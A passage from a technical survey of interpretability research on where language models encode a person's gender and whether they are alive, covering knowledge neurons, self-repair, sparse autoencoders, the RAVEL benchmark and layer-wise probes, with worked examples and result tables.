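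The 27,738 facts had about four knowledge neurons each. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of them on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations increased it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone reduced the probability by only 1.5%. This does not show that neurons found by sparse probing would have as little effect, because strong activation is a cruder criterion than a difference in activation between living and dead people.

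The method also worked for some attributes of people. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that appeared most often for occupations and erased their output weights. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 128% on prompts about occupations and by 4% on other prompts. The dataset also covers birthplace and place of death, but not gender or whether a person is alive.

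Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's topmost layers. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where the model produces the answer, so this is only weak evidence of which layers represent an attribute at a person's name.

### Neurons that promote the answer and neurons that activate them

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use a cheaper score that needs only one pass through the model. For a neuron at the last position of the prompt, it is

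Imp = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

where w is the correct next token, v is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and x is the stream just before the MLP adds its output. To get p, they multiply the vector by the unembedding matrix straight away, as if there were no more layers. The score thus measures how much the neuron directly promotes the answer.

The logarithm affects which layers stand out. A neuron that raises a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gets the same score as one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.5. Measured by plain probability, the second contributes 50 times as much. Since the answer usually becomes likely only near the end of the model, plain probability favours the last layers. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, it picked neurons in layers 23 to 31, while the logarithmic score picked them in layers 17 to 31. (These layer numbers start from 0.)

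Yu and Ananiadou tested the scores on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Setting the ten highest-scoring neurons for each question to zero cut the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Zeroing the ten most active neurons instead raised it slightly, to 22.9%. Zeroing 100 neurons and 200 units inside attention heads cut the probability by more than 99%, compared with about 0.1% for a random set of the same size.

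They call these units "value neurons". They also searched for "query neurons", which activate the value neurons without necessarily promoting the answer themselves. They found these by comparing the vector each neuron writes to the stream with the input weights of the value units in the attention heads. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the earlier neuron helps to activate the later unit. The neurons that served only as query neurons were mostly in the first 60% of the layers. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons per question reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 95%, compared with about 1% for random neurons.

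This matters for the failed ablation because a neuron at the surname can affect the answer only through later attention, so it would resemble a query neuron more than a value neuron. Yu and Ananiadou found that many value neurons promote recognisable groups of words, such as the names of countries, but few query neurons do. A neuron could therefore affect the model's answer about whether someone is alive without promoting the word "alive" or "dead".

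Some caution is warranted about the large effects, because the researchers used each question's correct answer to choose a new set of neurons for that question. Few of these neurons were shared across a whole category of questions. In Llama-7B, only one query neuron ranked among the top 300 for more than half of the questions about languages. A neuron that represents gender in general would have to matter for questions about many different people.

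### Facts or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that knowledge neurons store word patterns, not facts. They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In BERT, it found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and for none paired with "this" or "that". Zeroing this neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, as expected of a neuron for the plural. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but usually appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts.

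They also searched for neurons behind the choice between "himself" and "herself" in sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself". In LLaMA-2 7B, all five neurons for "herself" were in the last three layers, as were two of the three for "himself". One of those two "himself" neurons was also on the lists for singular nouns and plural verbs. In BERT, one neuron was on both the masculine and the feminine list. These overlaps make it hard to interpret the neurons as being for a person's gender alone.

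Another objection is that the edits seldom changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the neurons for "this" and "these" reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The earlier study by Dai and colleagues answers part of this critique. They found that the neurons for Ireland's capital were very active on a sentence that called Dublin the capital, but not on one that only mentioned Dublin and Ireland together. The two names appearing together can't explain that difference, although the word "capital" might. The edits may also have been weak because they involved only two to five neurons. The results of Yu and Ananiadou suggest that editing larger sets would change many more answers.

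Larger effects would still not show what the neurons represent. A score based on the probability of "Dublin" will find neurons that promote that word, whether or not they have anything to do with capitals. Niu and colleagues therefore propose testing whether an edit carries over to statements that follow from it. When they tested ROME, a method that edits the weights of an MLP layer, it changed the targeted answer in at least 96% of cases, but the edits carried over much less often. For example, after an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

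The same test would work for whether a person is alive. If changing a neuron makes the model answer "alive" for Goldman, the model should also describe Goldman in the present tense and stop giving a year of death. If only the one-word answer changes, the neuron probably affects only the choice between two words.

### Changing the gender of a sentence

The most direct recent test of gender neurons concerns wording. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* selects neurons by their activations, as sparse probing does, and intervenes afterwards. The researchers ran feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each neuron and each gender g, they compared the activations on that gender's sentences with those on the other two. One of their three measures is the standardised difference

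d = (μ_g − μ_rest) / √((σ²_g + σ²_rest) / 2)

where μ is the average activation and σ² its variance. The other two compare how often the neuron is active and how large the difference is relative to its average activation on the other sentences. The researchers assigned a neuron to the gender for which it scored highest, provided that it passed several thresholds.

They used two datasets. InclusiveGender contains sentences about people in various roles, each with one gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun. GCGender is smaller and contains adjectives associated with gender stereotypes, so some of the neurons selected with it may respond to a stereotype instead of gender. The table gives the share of selected neurons in each range of layers, again counted from 0.

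| Model and dataset | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–15 | Layers 16–25 | Layers 26 to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 47.3% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 41.1% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 78.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 90.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |

To test the neurons, the researchers asked each model to rewrite a sentence in a given gender. They left that gender's neurons active and switched off those for the other two. They then counted the gendered words in the output and compared the counts with those from a normal run on the same request.

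The changes were small. For feminine rewrites of InclusiveGender sentences, feminine words rose from 7.55% to 8.44% of all words in Llama 3.1, and from 7.98% to 8.15% in Qwen 2.5. For neutral rewrites in Llama 3.1, the share of neutral words fell slightly. Some effects also depended on the selection thresholds. In one test on GCGender, the chosen thresholds raised the share of feminine words by 0.07 percentage points, while other settings produced changes ranging from a decrease of 0.22 to an increase of 0.08. The study compares its neurons only with those from two other selection methods. A comparison with random neurons would have been useful because the effects are so small.

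Human ratings suggest a clearer benefit. Two annotators judged that 85% and 87% of the normal rewrites expressed the requested gender, compared with 99% and 94% after the intervention. One of them thought the intervention preserved the meaning slightly better, but the other's rating for meaning fell from 93% to 86%.

One example shows what the intervention affects. The original sentence was about a fireman who rescued a child and "carried him to safety". Asked for a feminine version, the model with the intervention wrote about a woman firefighter who rescued a girl. The request concerned the tone of the sentence, but the child's gender changed as well. (The normal run also changed the child's pronoun, though it kept the word "child".)

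### Gendered words and the gender of a person

These neurons may not be the ones that respond to Emma Goldman's gender at her surname. The prompt that generated the InclusiveGender sentences ruled out personal names, and the activation statistics cover every token, including words such as "she" and "policewoman". A neuron in the first layers can respond to such a word from the token alone, but responding to gender at "Goldman" requires context.

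Choosing a pronoun is a different task again. Before the model writes "herself", the neurons at that position have to make that word more probable than "himself". Dai and colleagues' method measures this effect, which helps explain why Niu and colleagues found most of their neurons for "himself" and "herself" in layers near the end of LLaMA-2.

| Study | Position of the neurons | What the method selects for | Where it finds neurons |
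|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Surname | Difference between women's and men's names | Top neuron plotted for each of the 32 layers, no peak named |
| *Neuron-Level Interventions* | Every token in the sentence | Difference between feminine, masculine and neutral sentences | Mostly early layers, with a second cluster at the end in one case |
| Niu and colleagues | Just before "himself" or "herself" | Effect on the choice of word | Mostly the last three layers of LLaMA-2 |

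The models also differ, so their layer numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even within one model, these three methods could find different neurons without contradicting one another. If ablating a neuron at the surname doesn't change the pronoun, the neuron could still be related to the person's gender, because the pronoun may depend on another word in the sentence.

### When later layers compensate

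Disabling a component may also have little effect because backup components take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage backups.

Researchers call this self-repair. Unlike ordinary redundancy, it involves a later component changing its behaviour after the ablation, so that component's contribution in a normal run does not show how much it could compensate.

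Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the whole training distribution. They found self-repair in every family. It was usually incomplete, though later layers sometimes overcompensated, and it varied greatly between prompts. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

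The first is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the unembedding, which roughly divides the final vector by its length. Suppose the vector has a component of 4 in the "dead" direction, half of it from one attention head, and a component of 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so "dead" scores 4/5 = 0.80. Without the head, the "dead" component is 2 and the length falls to about 3.6, so the score is 0.55. If the model had still divided by 5, the score would have been 0.40. The rescaling has made up for almost 40% of the loss, although no other component has added any information about the person.

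The second mechanism involves a small number of late neurons that normally subtract part of what earlier components add to the answer's score. If an earlier component adds less, these neurons also subtract less, which Rushing and Nanda call "anti-erasure". For example, earlier heads might add 4 to the score of "dead" and late neurons subtract 2, for a total of 2. If an ablation removes 2 of the 4, the late neurons may subtract only 1, leaving 1 instead of 0. *The Hydra Effect* likewise found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the score of the most likely token.

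Neither study ablated neurons for gender or being alive, and attention heads and layers are much larger than single neurons. Self-repair alone is also a weak explanation for the failed ablation in Pythia, because it is usually incomplete. Removing a neuron with a large effect should still change the scores, at least on average over many people. It seems more likely that each neuron contributed little, or that the fact was already in the residual stream.

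A researcher could test whether later MLP layers compensate for the loss of the neuron by ablating it at the surname while holding those layers' outputs there at their normal values. Attention has to remain free to change, because the ablation can reach the answer only through attention. If the lead of "dead" over "alive" falls further than it does when the MLP layers are free to respond, those layers were compensating. If the lead barely changes in either case, compensation by those layers isn't hiding the neuron's effect.

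## Can learned features separate one attribute from the others?

Ablating a single gender neuron may have had so little effect because a neuron is the wrong unit of analysis. If a model represents gender along a direction that runs across many polysemantic neurons, researchers have to find that direction. The two main methods are sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, and distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a few directions for one chosen attribute.

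An invented example shows why the unit matters. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. The model represents gender along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with positive scores for women, and field of work along (0.8, −0.6), with positive scores for physics and negative scores for literature. The vector at the last token of Albert Einstein's name is (1, −7). For the novelist Toni Morrison, it is (−1, 7). A researcher wants to change Einstein's gender to match Morrison's without changing his field.

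| Replaced with Morrison's value | Resulting vector | Gender score | Field score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −7) | −5 (male) | 5 (physics) |
| First coordinate | (−1, −7) | −6.2 (male) | 3.4 (physics) |
| Second coordinate | (1, 7) | 6.2 (female) | −3.4 (literature) |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 7) | 5 (female) | −5 (literature) |
| Gender direction only | (7, 1) | 5 (female) | 5 (physics) |

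Replacing the first coordinate changes neither attribute, and replacing the second changes both. Only the swap along the gender direction changes gender without changing the other attribute. The same problem arises with MLP neurons whenever an attribute is spread across several of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a finished model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for such networks, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector h, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

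h = ReLU(W_E · x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D · h + b_D

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of h is one latent, and the matching column of W_D is that latent's direction. There are far more latents than entries in x: a typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 latents for a stream 2,304 numbers wide. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |h_j|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that only a few latents are active on each token. TopK autoencoders instead keep the k most active latents and set the rest to zero, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens. Matryoshka autoencoders learn a hierarchy of broad and narrow features at the same time.

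The autoencoder's loss has no term for gender. Researchers hope that the sparsest description of the activations will use one latent per attribute, but the sparsity penalty can work against this. Suppose the vector at a name is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "female" and one for "dead". Two latents, each with an activation of 1, rebuild the vector exactly with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "dead woman" also rebuilds it exactly, but with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of only 1.41λ. If the combination is common enough, the autoencoder may learn this single latent and never separate the two attributes.

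Karvonen and colleagues describe a related problem, feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another. Being a queen implies being female, so a latent for queens can also supply the "female" direction, leaving the "female" latent inactive. A researcher would then see the "female" latent activate for most women but not for queens, with no obvious reason for the exception.

### Distributed alignment search

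Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the directions from their effect on the model's answers. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, write the intervention as

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ · (R · h_source − R · h_base)

The rows of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and they span a subspace. R · h gives how far the vector h extends along each row, and Rᵀ turns the difference between two such results back into a change to the full vector. In the example above, R is the single row (0.6, 0.8). R · h is −5 for Einstein and 5 for Morrison, so the intervention adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to Einstein's vector (1, −7), which gives (7, 1).

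To learn R, researchers run the rest of the model on h_new and compare its answer with the source person's attribute. They adjust R to make the two match as often as possible, without changing the model. This rewards directions that change gender, even if they also change the other attributes. A multi-task version, MDAS, therefore adds a second loss that penalizes changes to answers about other attributes that should stay the same.

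### The RAVEL benchmark

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MDAS and a benchmark for comparing such methods. The benchmark covers cities, verbs, physical objects, occupations and 928 Nobel laureates, and lists each laureate's gender, birth year, country of birth, field and award year. Each question is an unfinished text for the model to continue. One question about gender reads "name: Albert Einstein, gender:", and another imitates a prize citation that the model should continue with "his" or "her".

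The tests used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and only the 600 laureates and 60 question templates on which it did best. Its average accuracy on these was 94.3%, so a failed test rarely means that the model hadn't learned the fact.

Each test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching restricted to one feature. The question is about a base person, and the feature's new value at the last name token comes from a text about a source person, either another question or a Wikipedia sentence. For an attribute A and its feature F_A, the scores are:

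Cause(A) = E[ answer(x_A, F_A ← F_A(x′)) = A_source ]

Iso(A) = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_{B ≠ A} E[ answer(x_B, F_A ← F_A(x′)) = B_base ]

Disentangle(A) = ½ · ( Cause(A) + Iso(A) )

Here x_A is a question about attribute A of the base person, x′ is the text about the source person, n is the number of attributes and E is the average over all tests. Cause is the share of tests in which the targeted attribute changes as it should, and Iso (isolation) is the share in which the other attributes stay the same.

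Suppose a method has found a gender feature and we transfer it from Morrison to Einstein. The answers after the swap are invented.

| Question about Einstein | Answer before | Answer after | Correct after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | his | her | her |
| Field | Physics | Physics | Physics |
| Country of birth | Germany | Germany | Germany |
| Award year | 1921 | 1921 | 1921 |
| Birth year | 1879 | 1931 | 1879 |

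Cause is 1, because the gender changed. Isolation is 3/4, because the feature also carried over Morrison's birth year. The Disentangle score is 0.875. An intervention that changes nothing would have a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, and one that turns Einstein into Morrison completely would have a Cause of 1 and an Isolation of 0. Both would score 0.5, so a method's score is meaningful only above 0.5.

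### Gender is the easiest attribute to separate

The next table gives the results, in per cent, for laureates not used to train the methods. The last column averages the Disentangle scores of all five laureate attributes.

| Method | Gender: Cause | Gender: Isolation | Gender: Disentangle | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 81.0 | 4.3 | 42.7 | 36.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 63.7 | 71.3 | 67.5 | 48.2 |
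| Adversarial probe | 71.0 | 95.3 | 83.2 | 55.8 |
| Mask over coordinates | 71.7 | 92.6 | 82.2 | 57.8 |
| Mask, multi-task | 79.7 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 52.3 |
| DAS | 77.7 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 55.5 |
| MDAS | 78.0 | 93.4 | 85.7 | 60.8 |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. Swapping them was about as unselective as replacing the whole vector. It changed gender in 81% of tests but left the other attributes intact in only 4%. MDAS changed gender nearly as often and preserved the other attributes in 93% of cases. At least in this model, then, most of the gender information at the name lies in a subspace that the other attributes hardly depend on.

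The mask comes close to MDAS for gender, although it only selects coordinates of the residual stream instead of learning new directions. The autoencoder does much worse. When Huang and colleagues instead tested familiar laureates with new question templates, the autoencoder's Disentangle score for gender fell to 49.9%, no better than an intervention that does nothing. The autoencoder was an early one with 16,384 latents, and the researchers chose its gender latents with a linear classifier, not by their effect on answers.

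MDAS had much more trouble with other attributes:

| Attribute | Distinct values | Cause, new laureates | Isolation, new laureates | Cause, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 78.0 | 93.4 | 73.0 |
| Field | 7 | 58.0 | 86.9 | 72.0 |
| Country of birth | 81 | 28.0 | 88.8 | 72.8 |
| Award year | 118 | 4.0 | 83.6 | 27.4 |
| Birth year | 145 | 2.0 | 85.2 | 12.3 |

The low scores for country of birth and birth year have different causes. For country of birth, swapping principal components changed the answer for 70% of new laureates, so the information was present at the name. MDAS had learned directions that worked for the people in its training data but not for others. For birth year, the same swap succeeded in only 2.3% of cases. The model may add birth years in later layers or take them from other tokens of the name.

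Gender also has an advantage on the Cause score because its four values, "his", "male", "her" and "female", amount to two answers. An intervention that merely disrupts the original gender may therefore produce the right answer by luck. The formula for Cause also doesn't require the two people to differ in gender. Most laureates are men, and for a pair of men, an intervention that does nothing would count as a success. The Isolation score for gender doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the other four attributes.

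### What the scores reveal about layers

The laureate results all come from layer 7 of 32, 22% of the way through the model. Changing the gender subspace there changes the answer, so the vector at the surname already contains gender information by that layer, and later parts of the model still use it. That information may well come from the first name.

Huang and colleagues plot the scores layer by layer for only one attribute, the country a city is in. In the earliest layers, MDAS found no feature that worked for new cities. From layer 8 on, Cause was fairly high. Isolation rose from only 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually separates attributes as it processes the name.

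Another process could contribute to the same curve. Once the model has read a city's language from the vector at the city's name, changing that vector can no longer affect the answer about language, so Isolation rises even if country and language overlap as much as before. The layer that best separates country also may not be the best one for gender, since the researchers used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for laureates.

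No supervised method could separate certain pairs of attributes. Changing a feature for a city's country also changed the language the model associated with the city, and latitude and longitude stayed linked, though language and continent could be separated. This suggests that the model itself links some attributes.

Later methods have improved on DAS. HyperDAS uses a second network to choose both the tokens and the directions to intervene on, and Sun and colleagues report the best RAVEL results to date with it on Llama3-8B. They also warn that a powerful enough method could insert new information into the model instead of finding what is there. Non-linear methods brought substantial gains at locating such variables, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), but they raise the same concern. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared methods across a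 wider set of tasks and models. They found that DAS performed best and that autoencoder latents were no better than the raw coordinates of the hidden vector.

### Newer autoencoders on the same test

SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL with easier attributes. For laureates, it uses gender, field and country of birth, and omits the two year attributes on which the earlier methods failed. It also chooses latents by training a mask on 7,000 interventions. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the autoencoder's 48.2% above. Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 autoencoders, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. For comparison, MDAS combined with a mask scored 0.87.

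Matryoshka autoencoders did best with 40 to 200 latents active per token. Scores for most types of autoencoder rose when more than 400 were active, well above the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strict sparsity forces several concepts into one latent, as in the "dead woman" example.

Results published in 2026 still fall well short of 0.87:

- Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.706 for a widely used public autoencoder. Repeating the test with other random seeds hardly changed the score, so differences above about 0.004 are real.
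- In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), BatchTopK reached 0.745 and Matryoshka 0.743, both with hundreds of active latents. A new design scored 0.696 and 0.733 in two configurations.
- *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint that reduces feature absorption, but its RAVEL score is about the same as without the constraint.
- In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder scored 0.641 with the full training data and 0.657 with a hundredth of it.

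These scores average over several attributes of cities and laureates, so gender could be above or below them.

Surprisingly, a hundredfold cut in training data makes no difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. These scored up to 0.78 on the RAVEL test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders. Autoencoders with completely random, fixed directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62.

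This is likely because the mask can combine any of over 70,000 latents, so some combination can change gender and little else even if no single latent represents gender. A good score then shows that the attribute is separable in the model's activations, which MDAS had already shown, but not that the autoencoder has learned a feature for it.

Another SAEBench test involves gender directly. Researchers train a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it confuses gender with profession. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier can distinguish professors from nurses of either gender. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on this test too, but Chanin advises against using it. For two of four autoencoders, the score fell during training, which would mean that training made them worse.

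### What a latent detects and what it changes

A latent that is active for French cities does not necessarily make the model more likely to answer "France". Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using latents that the RAVEL mask had selected for a city's country. They removed one latent at a time in up to 64 prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. To measure whether a latent always has the same effect, they averaged the similarity between every two of these changes:

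C = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠k} cos(Δ_i, Δ_k)

Δ_i is the change in the scores for prompt i, and n is the number of prompts. C is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the scores in the same direction, and near 0 if the shifts are unrelated. They also looked for looser patterns, such as changes that stay within a few directions.

| Autoencoder | Latents selected for "country" | Active in at least 8 prompts | Effects within a few directions | One consistent effect |
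|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 | 1,078 | 5 |
| TopK | 2,828 | 1,167 | 424 | 14 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 | 530 | 6 |

The mask for a single attribute selected about a fifth of the ReLU autoencoder's latents, which fits the explanation for the random autoencoders' success. Almost none of the selected latents had one consistent effect.

A latent can still matter without having a single consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues also studied tasks in which the model must follow a rule given in the prompt. In one task, removing nine TopK latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents that were similarly active left it at about 94%. None of the first nine had a single consistent effect, which makes sense if they help the model look up a word, since the word differs from prompt to prompt.

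The study did not include gender. With only two main answers, a gender latent might behave more consistently than one for countries.

### Selective latents by layer

Most of these studies examine one layer, but Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained an autoencoder on every layer of a small eight-layer model. They had trained the model itself on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. They ran 665 short phrases such as "The girl" and "His wife" through the model and labelled each phrase with up to eleven concepts, including male, female, family, marriage and wealth.

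A latent counted as selective if its activation exceeded 5 and it responded to between 5 and 150 of the phrases. A latent's average precision for a concept is high if the phrases with that concept activate the latent most strongly. Polarity is the relative gap between a latent's best and second-best concept, so a low value means the latent mixes the two.

| Layer | Latents in the autoencoder | Selective latents | Average polarity |
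|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,688 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2,688 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3,584 | 34 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3,584 | 62 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 4,480 | 105 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 4,480 | 147 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 4,480 | 142 | 0.23 |

Later layers have more selective latents, but from layer 2 on, the selective latents tend to mix concepts more. Gender was among the clearest concepts. The best "male" latent had an average precision of 0.56 in layer 2, 0.74 in layer 6 and 0.67 in layer 7. "Female" was the main concept for 121 latents and "male" for 74, but the "female" latents more often responded to family or marriage too. Mahran and Simbeck tentatively suggest that this reflects the novels' female point of view.

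The rise in the number of selective latents is hard to interpret because more latents may pass the threshold in later layers just because activations are larger there. The threshold is 5 in every layer, while activations often grow with depth. The autoencoders' reconstruction error also rose thirteenfold from layer 1 to layer 8 even though the reconstructed vectors pointed in roughly the right direction, which is what larger activations would produce. The autoencoders are larger in later layers too, but their size grows by only two thirds, which is too little to explain the rise.

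The trend towards mixing also seems to conflict with RAVEL, where a city's country became easier to separate in later layers, but the two studies measure different things. A phrase such as "His wife" carries several of the labelled concepts at once, so a latent can appear to mix concepts that only occur together. The phrases also don't name anyone, so the counts apply to gendered words rather than to what the model has stored about a particular person.

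### Latents for being alive

RAVEL, SAEBench's version of it and *GPT and Prejudice* do not cover whether a person is alive, but the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues include passages about living and dead people. In Chanin's audit, the best single latent averaged 76% accuracy on these tasks and the best five averaged 80%. These averages don't show how well any latent tracked whether a person was alive. They also measure only detection, not whether changing a latent would leave a person's other attributes intact.

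Researchers could add whether a laureate is alive to RAVEL as a sixth attribute for laureates, but it would be harder to isolate than gender. Someone born in 1879 is certainly dead, so if a model says Einstein is alive but still gives 1879 as his birth year, its answers contradict each other. If the model infers death from the birth year, there may be no separate feature to find. A fairer test would swap the feature between a living and a dead laureate born in the same year, and check that gender, field and birth year stay the same.

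## At which layers can a person's attributes be decoded?

A single neuron or latent captures only part of what a layer contains. To find the layer where a fact becomes available, researchers usually train a probe on the whole residual stream at the last token of the person's name. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the probe can weight each number separately, so it can detect an attribute that no single neuron tracks well.

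Studies find that people's attributes can be partly decoded from the input embeddings. Decoding becomes much easier over roughly the first half of the layers and improves little after that. The main studies cover gender but not whether a person is alive. The closest attributes they cover are century of birth and year of death.

### How researchers make a layer profile

To make a layer profile, researchers train a separate probe for each layer, counting the input embedding as layer 0, and plot each probe's score on held-out people by layer. A common baseline is to always give the most frequent answer.

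A yes-or-no probe is enough for being alive, but not for occupation or birthplace. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, therefore trained probes to predict the answer word itself. Each probe turns the name's vector s into a new vector p:

p = A · (B · s) + b

B compresses s to 512 numbers, A expands the result to the stream's width, and b is a constant vector. The researchers then compare p with every token's row in the unembedding matrix. Training minimises

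L = 1 − cos(p, u)

where u is the row for the first token of the correct answer. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

Ranking all tokens by their similarity to p gives two scores. Hits@1 is the share of people for whom the correct token ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, so it also gives some credit for near misses. Here is an invented example for country of birth:

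| Person | Correct token | Its rank | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | France | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | Japan | 2 | 0.50 |
| C | Brazil | 1 | 1.00 |
| D | Kenya | 20 | 0.05 |

Hits@1 is 2/4 = 0.50, and the MRR is 2.55/4 = 0.64.

### Seven attributes in five models

Ravfogel and colleagues used 866 well-known people. They had the language model Claude list them with their attributes and told it to skip anyone about whom it had any doubt. The attributes were gender, religion, occupation, main language, and century, city and country of birth. The probes trained on 80% of the people, which left about 173 for testing. These are the averages over the seven attributes:

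| Model | MRR at layer 0 | MRR at best layer | Hits@1 at best layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.437 | 0.644 | 0.578 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.415 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 12 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.436 | 0.701 | 0.651 | 28 of 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.465 | 0.707 | 0.659 | 36 of 40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 12 of 40 |

Across the five models, the MRR rises from 0.44 at layer 0 to 0.69 at the best layer. Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50–80% of depth, based on all their data, which also covers companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For people alone, only Llama-3.2-1B has its best layer in that range. The best layers of the other four models are outside it, at depths ranging from 30% to 100%.

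This spread probably means little. The curves climb through the middle layers and then flatten, so tiny differences determine which layer scores highest. With 173 people in the test set, the standard error of Hits@1 for one attribute is nearly 4 percentage points. The best layers are also all multiples of four, which suggests that only some layers were tested. The point where a curve stops rising summarizes it better than its maximum does.

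Results were more regular on a second dataset, T-REx, which links Wikipedia text to Wikidata facts. The researchers used only facts whose correct first token was among the model's top three predictions. In all three models they tested, overall Hits@1 peaked at 0.53–0.55 at about 75% of depth and dipped slightly at the last layer. Always giving the most common answer scored 0.14–0.18. Scores varied widely by attribute. They reached about 0.85 in each model for the languages a person speaks and about 0.55 for citizenship, but only 0.30 and 0.35 for place of birth in the two Llama models. T-REx has facts about people's gender, but the comparison did not include them.

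Ravfogel and colleagues plotted each attribute of the 866 people separately, using Qwen3-14B at its best layer. Gender and country of birth were among the easier attributes to decode, and religion and occupation were among the harder ones. As in RAVEL, part of gender's advantage comes from having only two common answers. If 80% of the people were men, a probe that ignored the name and always ranked "male" first and "female" second would have a Hits@1 of 0.80 and an MRR of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The constant b lets a probe do this without learning anything from the vectors. A score of 0.85 for gender could therefore be less impressive than 0.50 for occupation.

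The same effect raises the average at layer 0, where gender alone, with an MRR of 0.90, would contribute 0.13 of the 0.44. Names also carry clues at this layer, since many reveal a person's likely gender or language. The clues available to the probe depend on its input, which the study describes both as the vector at the last name token and as an average over the whole name. At layer 0, only the average would include the first name. The study reports that the two choices gave results of similar size.

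### A name as a sum of attributes

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a simple linear map can recover so many attributes from one vector because the vector for a name is a sum of vectors for the person's attributes. If so, the model can answer a question by selecting the relevant part of the sum, without looking up each fact separately.

They prove that this can work in a one-layer transformer where every name is a single token. Each attribute value has a code made of +1s and −1s. Each relation, such as gender, has its own block of coordinates, and the name's vector holds the right code in each block. Take two-number codes, with "female" as (1, 1) and "dead" as (−1, 1). Goldman's vector is then

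(1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0)

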